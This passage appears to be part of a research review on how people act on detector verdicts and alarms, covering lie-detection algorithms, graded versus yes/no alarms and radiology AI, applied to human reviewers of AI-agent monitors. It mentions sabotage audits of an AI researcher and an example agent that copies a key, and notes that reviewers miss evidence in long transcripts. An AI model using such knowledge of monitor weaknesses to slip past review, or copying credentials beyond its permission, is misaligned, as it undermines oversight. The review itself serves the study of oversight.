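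Another group of judges could move the slider by only 10 points in either direction. They caught 60% of the lies and wrongly accused 26% of the honest writers, whereas the algorithm alone wrongly accused 40%. Their overall accuracy was 67%, and their AUROC was almost the same as the algorithm's. In effect, the judges made the algorithm's cutoff stricter without improving its ability to tell lies from truth. Where lies are rare, the drop in false accusations might be worth more than the lost detections, but the cutoff could be moved without using judges.

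### Accusation rates with and without an algorithm

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accuse others of lying. They asked online participants to describe a real weekend plan and then invent one, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the invented plan. They trained a language model on these statements to detect lies. The model was right 66.9% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also labeled 47% of the true statements as lies.

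The researchers then recruited 2,040 judges, who each read one statement and decided whether it was true. Judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. They earned £0.50 for a correct decision. Each of four groups had 510 judges:

- One group had no algorithm.
- One saw the algorithm's yes-or-no verdict whether they wanted it or not.
- One could buy the verdict for £0.05.
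- One received the same offer, but anyone who accepted got a refund instead of a verdict.

| Group | Accusation rate | Lies caught | True statements called lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19.2% | 16% | 23% | 46.5% |
| Verdict imposed | 30.4% | 37% | 24% | 56.5% |
| Verdict for sale | 31.8% | 33% | 31% | 50.8% |
| Verdict offered, then withheld | 23.1% | 22% | 25% | 48.4% |

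(The two middle columns follow from the published accusation rates and accuracy.)

Giving judges the algorithm's verdict whether or not they wanted it raised the accusation rate by 11 percentage points. These judges caught 54 more lies than the group without an algorithm and wrongly accused only three more honest writers. Chance probably made the algorithm look more helpful than it was, since it often accused honest writers and the unaided judges did slightly worse than guessing.

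The judges were still less likely to agree with the algorithm when it classified a statement as a lie (40.2% agreed) than when it classified one as truthful (87.0%). Loconte and colleagues found the same asymmetry, but it was much smaller in their study.

### The minority who asked for a verdict

When judges could buy the algorithm's verdict, 31.4% did, and they usually followed it. They accused the writer in 84.9% of the cases where the algorithm flagged a lie and believed the writer in 94.4% of the cases where it did not. Judges who chose not to buy the verdict accused 19.7% of writers, nearly the same share as judges without an algorithm.

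The buyers' accusations came mainly from the verdict, rather than from a tendency to be suspicious. The researchers withheld the verdict from some judges who had asked to buy one. These judges accused 28.1% of writers, and the judges who had not asked accused 20.8%. That difference could be due to chance, and it is far too small to explain an accusation rate of 84.9%.

Judges who bought the verdict may still have been unusually willing to trust an algorithm, since judges were more likely to ask for it if they thought the algorithm was better than they were. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that, in planning tasks, people with more confidence in the AI requested its advice more often and followed it more closely.

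A calculation supports this explanation. Suppose 31% of the judges with an imposed verdict would have bought it, and followed it as faithfully as the real buyers did. The other 69% must then have accused about 20% of the writers the algorithm labelled as liars and about 16% of those it labelled as truthful to produce the observed averages, which means they more or less ignored the verdict. But payment could also have changed people's behaviour. Someone who has spent £0.05 on advice may feel committed to using it, and von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a free verdict might attract more users, but that they might follow it less.

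### Resistance and rising accusations together

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they make different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues compared judges who saw a verdict with judges who did not. Loconte and colleagues compared participants' judgments with the AI's and had no unaided group, so they could not measure whether the AI increased accusations. For example, someone might accuse 20% of a group of writers unaided, but 40% if an algorithm called them all liars. The algorithm would have doubled the accusation rate, even though the person rejected most of its accusations.

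The answer format adds to the apparent conflict. A participant who answered 31 after the accurate AI made a very confident accusation differed from the AI by about 26 points. On a yes-or-no question, the same participant would probably have accused the writer and been counted as agreeing with the AI.

Choice explains why the buyers followed accusations so readily, but it accounts for only part of the gap because accusations also rose among judges who had no choice.

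Money is a less convincing explanation. Loconte and colleagues paid participants a flat £1.80, and the participants' answers had no consequences for the writers. The researchers suspect that real consequences would have made people even warier of confident accusations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports that monetary stakes made people more likely to override an AI's advice. This suggests that the judges in von Schenk's study, who were paid for accuracy, should have resisted the AI's accusations more. But a bonus for accuracy also gives people a reason to accuse when they know that half of the statements are lies. What the researchers told judges about the algorithm may have mattered more. Von Schenk and colleagues said that it outperformed people on average, whereas Kleinberg and Verschuere, who also paid for accuracy, described theirs only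 as an AI program trained on some statements.

None of these three experiments included a human accuser, so they can't show whether people were resisting machines or accusations in general. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, an account of two 2026 experiments by the researchers who ran them, suggests that people resist accusations whether they come from a human or a machine. In the first experiment, participants were somewhat less willing to accept a manager's negative judgment of an employee than a positive one, and it made no significant difference whether the manager was a person or an AI.

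Professionals may be more willing to accept a harsh verdict from an AI than from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the mark was too low, teachers who believed it came from an AI left an error 22% (0.3 points) larger than teachers who believed it came from a colleague. When the mark was too high, the source made no detectable difference. A low mark is milder than an accusation of lying, but both are unfavourable judgments of a person.

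### Accusing a person and flagging an agent

Reviewers may accuse a software agent more readily than a person, because an agent has no reputation or bonus to lose and truth-default theory is about how people treat what other people tell them. In the sabotage audits by Shenoy and colleagues, where the accused was an AI researcher played by a human expert, auditors were at least 54% confident of sabotage in about 41% of the projects. The unaided judges in von Schenk's study made accusations in 19% of their cases. Both groups knew that half of their cases were bad, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is only weak evidence that people accuse agents more readily.

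Some flags do indirectly implicate a person. In the copied-key session, the engineer may have allowed the agent to use the key, so a reviewer who confirms the flag may start an inquiry into a colleague. A customer whose session is flagged can lose their account. In such cases, reviewers could show the same reluctance to accuse. They could also hesitate to confirm a flag for practical reasons, for example if doing so means stopping a project that many people depend on.

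Reviewers of agents also have more evidence to check. Someone reading a stranger's weekend plans can't verify them, and most people are poor at guessing whether they are true. But if a monitor says an agent copied a key, a reviewer who doubts it can look for the command in the transcript. Reviewers who disagree with a monitor should therefore be better informed than people who disagree with a lie detector, although reviewers often miss evidence in long transcripts.

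Half of the statements in these experiments were lies. Reluctance to accuse makes more sense when misbehaviour is rare and most flags are false, but readily accepting a verdict that clears someone is a problem even then. More than a quarter of the statements that von Schenk's algorithm cleared were lies, yet judges agreed with 87% of those verdicts. Reviewers who almost never see a bad session would have even less reason to question a "clear".

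Reviewers who can choose whether to open a monitor's verdict will probably split as the judges did. Those who open it may follow nearly every accusation, and the rest will work as if there were no monitor. The average would look like moderate trust, which might describe none of the reviewers. In von Schenk's study, judges were 56.5% accurate when everyone was shown the verdict and 50.8% accurate when they had to buy it, while the algorithm itself was 66.9% accurate. Researchers could test how much of the remaining resistance to the verdict is social by showing two groups the same flagged session log and telling one that it came from an employee and the other that it came from an AI agent.

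## Laboratory tests of yes/no alarms and graded alarms

People who respond to a warning light on a control panel aren't accusing anyone, so reluctance to accuse can't explain their responses. Alarm researchers can also set a detector's accuracy exactly and change only the form of its message. In many of their experiments, participants do a second task at the same time, because pilots and plant operators rarely watch a single display.

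### An alarm and a person in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an alarm and its operator as one detection system with two stages. The alarm checks the incoming data, and when it sounds, the operator examines the case and confirms or rejects the alarm. Both work from noisy versions of the same events, so the operator is more likely to misjudge an event that the alarm has misjudged.

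Designers usually choose the cutoff that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this cutoff is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, because the operator's workload also matters. A loose cutoff does little harm when the operator has time to examine every alert, but a busy operator may only glance at each one. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods's analysis found that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

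### How false alarms erode the response to later ones

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how the cry-wolf effect changes with an alarm's precision. The share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% when half of the alarms were correct to 90% when nine in ten were. Many more participants ignored nearly every alarm once precision fell below 40%. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, note that real alarms often have a precision below 30%.

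At middling precision, many people respond to roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be correct. This habit, called *probability matching*, can lower accuracy. Suppose that 70% of alarms are correct, ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, and the person has no other evidence. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 70% of the time, but someone who responds to a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

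Ignoring an alarm can therefore be sensible. If only 43% of alarms are correct and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a person who can't check the alarms does best to ignore them all. Ignoring them becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, which is usually why the designer chose a loose cutoff.

### Adding a warning stage

A *likelihood alarm* has more than one cutoff, so it can distinguish a probable problem from a possible one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988 and tested a four-level version on people who were also doing a tracking task. When the tracking was difficult, participants made better decisions with the graded alarm, but their tracking did not improve. The experiment had only four participants.

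In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 participants in a simulated chemical plant. The participants' main job was to calculate and send orders for chemicals. Every eight seconds, an automatic check also gave a green light or an alert for a finished product, and participants decided whether to repair it. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points each time they repaired a good product or let a faulty one through.

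Of every 100 products, 30 were faulty. All of the alarms that Wiczorek, Manzey and their colleagues compared in this and two later experiments had a d′ of about 1.7 and differed only in their cutoffs:

| Alarm | Alerts per 100 products | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Loose yes/no | 68 alarms | 43% |
| Three-stage | 16 alarms, 52 warnings | 88%, 29% |
| Four-stage | 16 alarms, 18 stronger warnings, 34 weaker warnings | 88%, 50%, 18% |
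| Strict yes/no | about 34 alarms | 69% |

The 2014 experiment compared the loose yes/no alarm with the three-stage one. The half of participants who had no way to check an alert responded to about 70% of alerts with the yes/no alarm. With the three-stage alarm, they responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. The cry-wolf effect persisted, but mainly for the warnings, which were usually false.

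Participants with the three-stage alarm made significantly fewer wrong decisions. The response rates imply about 25 wrong decisions per 100 products, compared with 37 for the yes/no alarm. (Without a way to check, participants couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same kind, so the expected number of errors follows from how often they responded.)

The other participants could click to see a picture of the product's raw data, which settled the question. Those with the yes/no alarm checked 92% of the alerts. Those with the three-stage alarm checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and acted on the rest without checking. Both groups made far fewer wrong decisions than people who couldn't check, and the type of alarm no longer made a difference.

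The three-stage alarm still left people more time for their main job. Across both conditions, its users completed more correct orders, a moderate difference. In the group that could check, however, they made only slightly fewer checks, 54 per 100 products instead of 63. Checking was quick and always gave the right answer, which is rarely true of reading a long transcript.

People who could check came to trust the yes/no alarm slightly more over time and the three-stage alarm less. The researchers suggest that this was because people with the three-stage alarm mostly checked its warnings, which were usually false, and often accepted its alarms without checking. Reviewers of AI agents might form a similarly distorted view of a monitor if they open only its doubtful cases.

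### Whether a fourth stage helps

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk added a four-stage alarm and tested it on 44 students who could not check the alerts. People with the yes/no alarm responded to 38 of its 68 alerts. With three stages, they responded to all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. With four, they responded to all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 stronger warnings and one of the 34 weaker ones.

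Those averages imply the following errors per 100 products, if people never repaired a product with a green light (the figures are rounded):

| Alarm | Faulty products missed | Good products repaired | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose yes/no | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Three-stage | 13 | 11 | 23 |
| Four-stage | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The four-stage alarm led to significantly fewer wrong decisions than the three-stage alarm, which did better than the yes/no alarm. Most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly, but with about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference of three or four missed faults.

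Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared alarms with three, four and five stages in a study of 48 participants. Participants made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but five stages were not significantly better than four.

### A strict alarm beats a graded one

People with the four-stage alarm acted on its two upper stages most of the time and almost never on the weaker warnings. They may have treated it as a yes/no alarm with a stricter cutoff. To test this, Zirk and colleagues added a strict yes/no alarm with its cutoff between the upper two stages and the weaker warnings. They randomly assigned 60 students, who again had no way to check the alarms, to one of the four alarms.

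With the strict yes/no alarm, the combined d′ of person and alarm was significantly higher than with any other alarm, and people missed the fewest faults. The four-stage alarm led to a higher d′ than the loose yes/no alarm. The three-stage alarm did too, but that difference was not significant. The type of alarm made no difference to the number of correct orders.

The strict alarm itself missed about seven of the 30 faults, while the loose one missed only one. Everyone with the strict alarm had exactly the same results, evidently because they all responded to every alarm and to nothing else. But people with the loose alarm ignored so many correct alarms that they missed more faults overall than people with the strict alarm did.

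However, the comparison put the loose alarm at a disadvantage. It went off for about 56% of the good products, and because missed faults and unnecessary repairs carried equal penalties, its users would have done better to ignore it completely. The "strict" cutoff was only slightly stricter than neutral. The experiment therefore shows that a well-placed single cutoff can do as well as several, but it doesn't show that stricter is always better. If the penalty for missing a fault had been ten times the penalty for an unnecessary repair, the loose alarm would have been the better one to obey.

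Wickens and Colcombe found that a looser cutoff had the opposite effect on student pilots, who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. Twelve pilots had an alert that produced as many misses as false alarms, and another 12 had one that produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected collisions much more accurately (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89) and also did better at the tracking task.

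The pilots could see the traffic for themselves and so could reject a false alarm, whereas the Berlin participants could only guess. About 70% of the pilots' alerts were also correct, even with the looser cutoff. The looser alert sometimes made pilots respond later, which gave them more time to see where the aircraft were heading. Wickens and Colcombe admit they cannot fully explain such a large gain and warn against expecting a similar one where most alerts are false.

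### Advice about a picture that people can already see

When people are already looking at the evidence, graded advice seems to help much less. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. An automated aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer before the image appeared. Participants had no second task, and the image stayed on the screen until they responded.

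Two of the three experiments showed the strength of the aid's evidence as a number, for example "Orange 2.14". The other showed only the colour. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 with the number and by 0.55 without it. In all three experiments, people fell well short of what they could have achieved:

| How the decision is made | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.2 |
| Person with the aid, as measured | 2.7 |
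| Copying the aid every time | 3.0 |
| Ideal use of its yes/no answer | 3.4 |
| Ideal use of its graded answer | 3.7 |

(The figures follow from the average gaps that Bartlett and McCarley report between their participants and several mathematical models.)

Participants would have done better by copying the aid. They lost about 0.7 in d′ by using even its yes/no answer poorly, while the number could have added only about 0.3 for a perfect user. Poor use of the yes/no answer was clearly the larger problem, but the experiments can't rule out a small benefit from the number. The uncertainty interval for the first comparison allowed for an advantage of up to 0.27, nearly all of the possible gain.

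*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested whether a more understandable number would help, using the same kind of task and an equally accurate aid. The aid always gave a yes/no answer, along with a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression of confidence, or words combined with a visual display. People did about equally well with each format, and their performance matched some of the least efficient models. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to dramatically improve how people use such aids.

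### How far advice should move a person's cutoff

The ideal response to advice follows from signal detection theory. Let p be the probability of a signal (a real problem, in the case of a monitor) once the advice is known. Before looking at the evidence, the odds are then p / (1 − p). If a person's own evidence x is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, it multiplies those odds by exp(d′x). When both errors cost the same, the person should answer "signal" whenever the resulting odds exceed 1:

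p / (1 − p) × exp(d′x) > 1

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the ideal cutoff, which *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, states in this form:

c = ln(b) / d′, where b = (1 − p) / p

Suppose an aid's "yes" is right 93% of the time and the person's own d′ is 2. Then b is 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, and its natural logarithm is −2.59. Dividing that by d′ shows that the cutoff should move from zero to about −1.29, so the person should reject the advice only if their own evidence points quite strongly the other way. After an equally reliable "no", the cutoff should move to about +1.29.

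In the 2017 experiments, participants' estimated cutoffs were −0.54 after a "yes" and +0.60 after a "no". The ideal cutoffs were −1.19 and +1.19, slightly closer to zero than in the example because participants' own d′ was a little above 2. Participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this a "sluggish" strategy.

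Of 100 cases in which the aid answers "yes", 93 are real signals and seven are not, so someone who copies the aid makes seven errors. A person with a d′ of 2 who used the ideal cutoff of −1.29 would make about five, by correcting some of the aid's mistakes and rejecting very few of its correct answers. With a cutoff of −0.54, the same person would catch more of the aid's mistakes but reject about six correct answers, for a total of eight errors.

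It's less certain that people shift a cutoff. A rival model, in which people settle disagreements by deferring to the aid at random, fitted the data equally well. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the cutoff model because the rival required people's rates of deferring to be spread evenly from never to always, which they find implausible. But the judges who could buy a lie detector's verdict split into followers and non-followers, so large differences between people are possible. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) found that people needed less evidence to agree with an alarm than to disagree with it, which gives the cutoff model some support.

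People in these experiments shifted their cutoffs too little, which made them too sceptical because the aid was usually right. The same error could make reviewers of rare misbehaviour too credulous. If only 10% of a monitor's alerts are correct, b is 9, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should use a cutoff of +1.10. Among the 111 alerts in the copied-key example, this reviewer would confirm five of the 11 real problems and wrongly confirm two harmless sessions. A reviewer who moved only half as far from neutral would confirm seven real problems and six harmless sessions. A company that considers a miss worse than a false accusation might prefer the second reviewer. These figures are calculated rather than measured, though Bartlett and McCarley note that people also adjust too little when signals become rarer or more common.

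### Choosing a case and judging it

The results of the two groups of experiments are consistent if graded alarms mainly help people choose which alerts to spend time on, and add little once they are examining a case. Participants in the colour task didn't have to choose, because they all looked at every image. In the chemical plant task, choosing was most of the job. When participants there could look at the raw data, graded alarms no longer improved their decisions but still helped them get more of their other work done. A visual search experiment by St. John and Manes (2002) also fits this explanation, since participants could hover over a location for a clearer view and did better with six levels of likelihood than with a yes/no alarm.

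Graded alarms improved accuracy most when people could not check the evidence themselves. The grade then helped them decide when to act rather than where to look. People can use all the information a grade adds when the alarm is their only evidence, but may use very little of it when they have good evidence of their own.

Wickens and Colcombe also gave their pilots a three-level alert. It brought no general benefit, though it should have helped pilots who had to divide their attention. In one experiment, tracking errors were about 7% larger than with the yes/no alert, and when tracking was difficult the pilots responded more slowly to the three-level alert. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had found the opposite. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the middle level indicated how close an aircraft would come rather than how likely a collision was. The objection is only partly convincing, since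 the middle level marked the cases that were hardest to judge.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that a graded alarm had no benefit over a yes/no alarm when they made checking take longer, even though each avoided check should then save more time. The two later chemical-plant experiments also failed to reproduce the improvement in participants' performance on their main job, although participants in those experiments had no checks to avoid.

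There is therefore fairly good evidence that graded alarms improve decisions when people can't examine a case, and weaker evidence that they save time when people can. Reviewers of AI agents have to choose which transcripts to open and then judge what they read. A monitor's score may help them choose transcripts but add little to their judgment of what they read.

### Which figures to disclose about a detector

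A monitor can also state its overall accuracy, which stays the same from case to case. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested three such statements on 60 students. The students kept a group of simulated drones on course while looking for a person in the drones' photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. A detector announced "Danger" when it classified a photograph as showing a person.

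One group learned how often the detector was right overall. Another learned its *predictive values*, which are the probability of a threat when there is an alert (its precision) and the probability of no threat when there is no alert. The third learned the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the detector did not flag. People often confuse the third group's figures with predictive values, although the two can differ widely when threats are rare.

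The statements did not significantly affect how well people detected threats, how much they trusted the detector or how often they accepted an alert without checking, but they did affect what people did when the detector was silent. With the less accurate detector, people who knew the predictive values left 84% of the silent cases unchecked, compared with 47% of those who knew the overall accuracy and 38% of those who knew the detection rate. Combined scores for both tasks averaged 11.0, 10.6 and 9.9 points per trial for the three groups, respectively. The predictive-value group outscored the detection-rate group mainly by steering the drones better, which supports the idea that information about likelihood helps people divide their attention.

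People don't know which silences are wrong, so they should check all silent cases if a check is worthwhile on average, and none if it isn't. Du and colleagues instead describe the predictive values as a gold standard for behaviour, which is probability matching again. They reason that if silence is right 92% of the time, people should leave about 92% of silent cases unchecked.

Du and colleagues expect predictive values to be even more useful when threats are rarer. But these values could also be misleading for a company looking for rare misbehaviour, because almost every session without an alarm can be harmless even if the monitor misses nearly half of the bad sessions, as in the copied-key example. If a company tells its reviewers how often sessions without an alarm are harmless, it would help to tell them the detection rate too.

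### Graded alarms for luggage screeners

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested yes/no and graded alarms on students who examined every image themselves. The students had nine seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a forbidden item, and 30% of the images did. An automated aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each student used both a yes/no alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and a graded alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". With both alarms, the aid also drew a red rectangle around any item it detected.

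The type of alarm made no significant difference with the two less accurate aids. With the most accurate aid (90%), people did significantly worse with the graded alarm (d′ = 1.87) than with the yes/no alarm (about 2.8). The aid alone scored 2.56. Adding uncertain messages to an accurate aid may have encouraged people to overrule it. As in the colour task, grading did not clearly help people who were already looking.

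The evidence is weak, because each accuracy group had only six people. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18 but explains only one exclusion, of a participant who had been less accurate than the aid. Zhou was testing whether people do worse than their aid, so excluding that participant made the group look better. Nobody worked without the aid, so the experiment can't show how much the aid helped.

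In a third arrangement, called an automated decision, the system hid every bag it judged safe, and the students rechecked only the ones it flagged. This closely resembles a threshold alert. Zhou did not compare detection performance in this arrangement with the other two, because people judged different sets of bags. Students using the 70% aid considered the arrangement unacceptable. Those using the 90% aid gave it the highest trust ratings, although only the rating for perceived reliability differed significantly between the arrangements. Even at 90% accuracy, the system would have kept screeners from seeing three of every 30 bags that contained a forbidden item.

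## Radiologists shown a suggested category, a probability or a safety alert

In most of the alarm experiments, at least 30% of cases were real signals, and many participants were students. In breast screening, the reviewers are trained doctors and real signals are much rarer. Radiologists in Germany's screening programme find cancer in about six of every 1,000 women. Their decisions can also often be checked later, because a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer and some of the cancers they miss cause symptoms before the next screening.

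Researchers have studied several kinds of AI output in radiology, including suggested categories, probabilities, risk scores and alerts that appear only after the radiologist has judged the scan. They used different methods for each, so some of their results are much stronger evidence than others about the effect of the format itself.

### A suggested category that is sometimes wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

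| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it helped a lot when it was wrong. When the suggestion overstated how suspicious an image was, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

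This design isolates anchoring better than a study of a working AI could. A working AI often makes mistakes on images that are also hard for people, so radiologists might rate those images incorrectly even if they never saw its answer. In this study, the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the errors didn't have to fall on the hardest images. Seeing the wrong category is therefore the most likely reason that accuracy dropped so much.

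The researchers did not compare these ratings with ratings made without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, correct suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 40.

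The drop also does not prove that the radiologists trusted the suggestions too much. After ten correct suggestions in a row, they could reasonably expect the next one to be right. Someone who copied all 40 of the later suggestions would have rated 28 images correctly. The averages in the table imply about 25 correct ratings for inexperienced radiologists, 26 for moderately experienced ones and 28 or 29 for very experienced ones. The two less experienced groups therefore lost more by departing from correct suggestions than they gained by overruling wrong ones. Participants in the coloured-dots experiments also did worse than they would have done by copying the aid.

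*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that includes the missing comparison. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without an AI's findings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell to 23%, from 63% without the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, so the experiment can't establish that very experienced radiologists are unaffected by an AI's mistakes, and those in the mammography experiment clearly were affected.

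Radiologists may accept an AI's findings more readily over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. Rejection rates alone don't show whether the radiologists learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking it as carefully.

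RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports Dratsch's suggestion that showing the probability of each output could reduce the bias.

### A probability for each chest X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how radiologists use such probabilities. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking study that used GPT-4o's probabilities.) In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past cases. Depending on the experimental setup, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities for various medical conditions, or both. The radiologists gave their own probability for each medical condition and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

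Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of these answers by comparing them with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covered two broad types of abnormality.

The AI was good enough to be useful. Its AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, and ideally combining its probabilities with the radiologists' own judgments would have raised the AUROC to 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average their estimates did not get significantly closer to the experts' opinion. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%, so they could benefit from extra information.

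Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. The probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but made those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

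### Why an uncertain number can do harm

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a formula for how a person combines the AI's prediction with their own reading:

ln(final odds) = b × ln(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × ln(odds from the person's own reading)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the AI gives this number if the patient has the condition, divided by the probability that it gives the same number if the patient does not. In ideal use, b and d both equal 1, and the ratio reflects only what the AI's number adds to what the person already knows.

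The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own (b was smaller than d), which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This second error, which the researchers call *signal dependence neglect*, amounts to counting some of the evidence twice.

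Suppose that one patient in five has a certain condition. A radiologist examines a faint shadow and puts the chance of the condition at 10%, and the AI then gives 50%. Because the base rate is only 20%, the AI's 50% is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the radiologist treats it as independent evidence, their estimate rises to 31%. But if the AI's number is based on the same shadow and adds no information, the estimate should stay at 10%.

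A radiologist who makes both mistakes, giving the AI half the weight it would deserve if it were independent evidence, ends up at 18%. Here, automation neglect partly offsets the double counting. When the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, automation neglect only makes the radiologist's estimate worse.

Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone can't make the AI's help harmful. A person who makes only this mistake adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change becomes correct given all the evidence. Double counting, however, can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. This fits the pattern in the results, where an uncertain AI misled radiologists who had rightly seen nothing wrong.

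*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect in a separate experiment on AI recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists neglected the AI's predictions because they reasoned badly or because they misunderstood what the predictions meant. Only 16% thought that the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Because of these mistakes, the best arrangement in the researchers' calculations gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Rajpurkar, another of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separate human and AI roles, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025).

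Reviewers of AI agents could make the same mistake. A monitor's high score adds little information if it is based on one odd command that the reviewer has already examined and found harmless. But the experiment only compared showing probabilities with showing no AI output, so it can't show whether a verdict or an alert would have led to better decisions.

### An alert after the radiologist has called a scan normal

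*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The analysis included 461,818 of them. Two radiologists read each woman's scan independently. If either found it suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests.

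The AI used two cutoffs to turn its internal score into messages. Before anyone read the scans, it tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal". The most suspicious 1.5% had no tag at first, but if a radiologist using the AI called one of them normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The remaining scans had neither a tag nor an alert.

At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of the women. The alerts in this group had the following results:

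| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown after a radiologist had called the scan normal | 2,233 |
| Alerts that the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is close to the 10% precision of the stricter alert in the copied-key example. In the laboratory, many people ignored nearly all alarms when fewer than 40% were correct. These radiologists may have taken alerts more seriously because the alerts were rare, about one for every 117 women, and because the radiologists could check the marked area immediately. The median reading time for a scan suspicious enough for an alert was 99 seconds.

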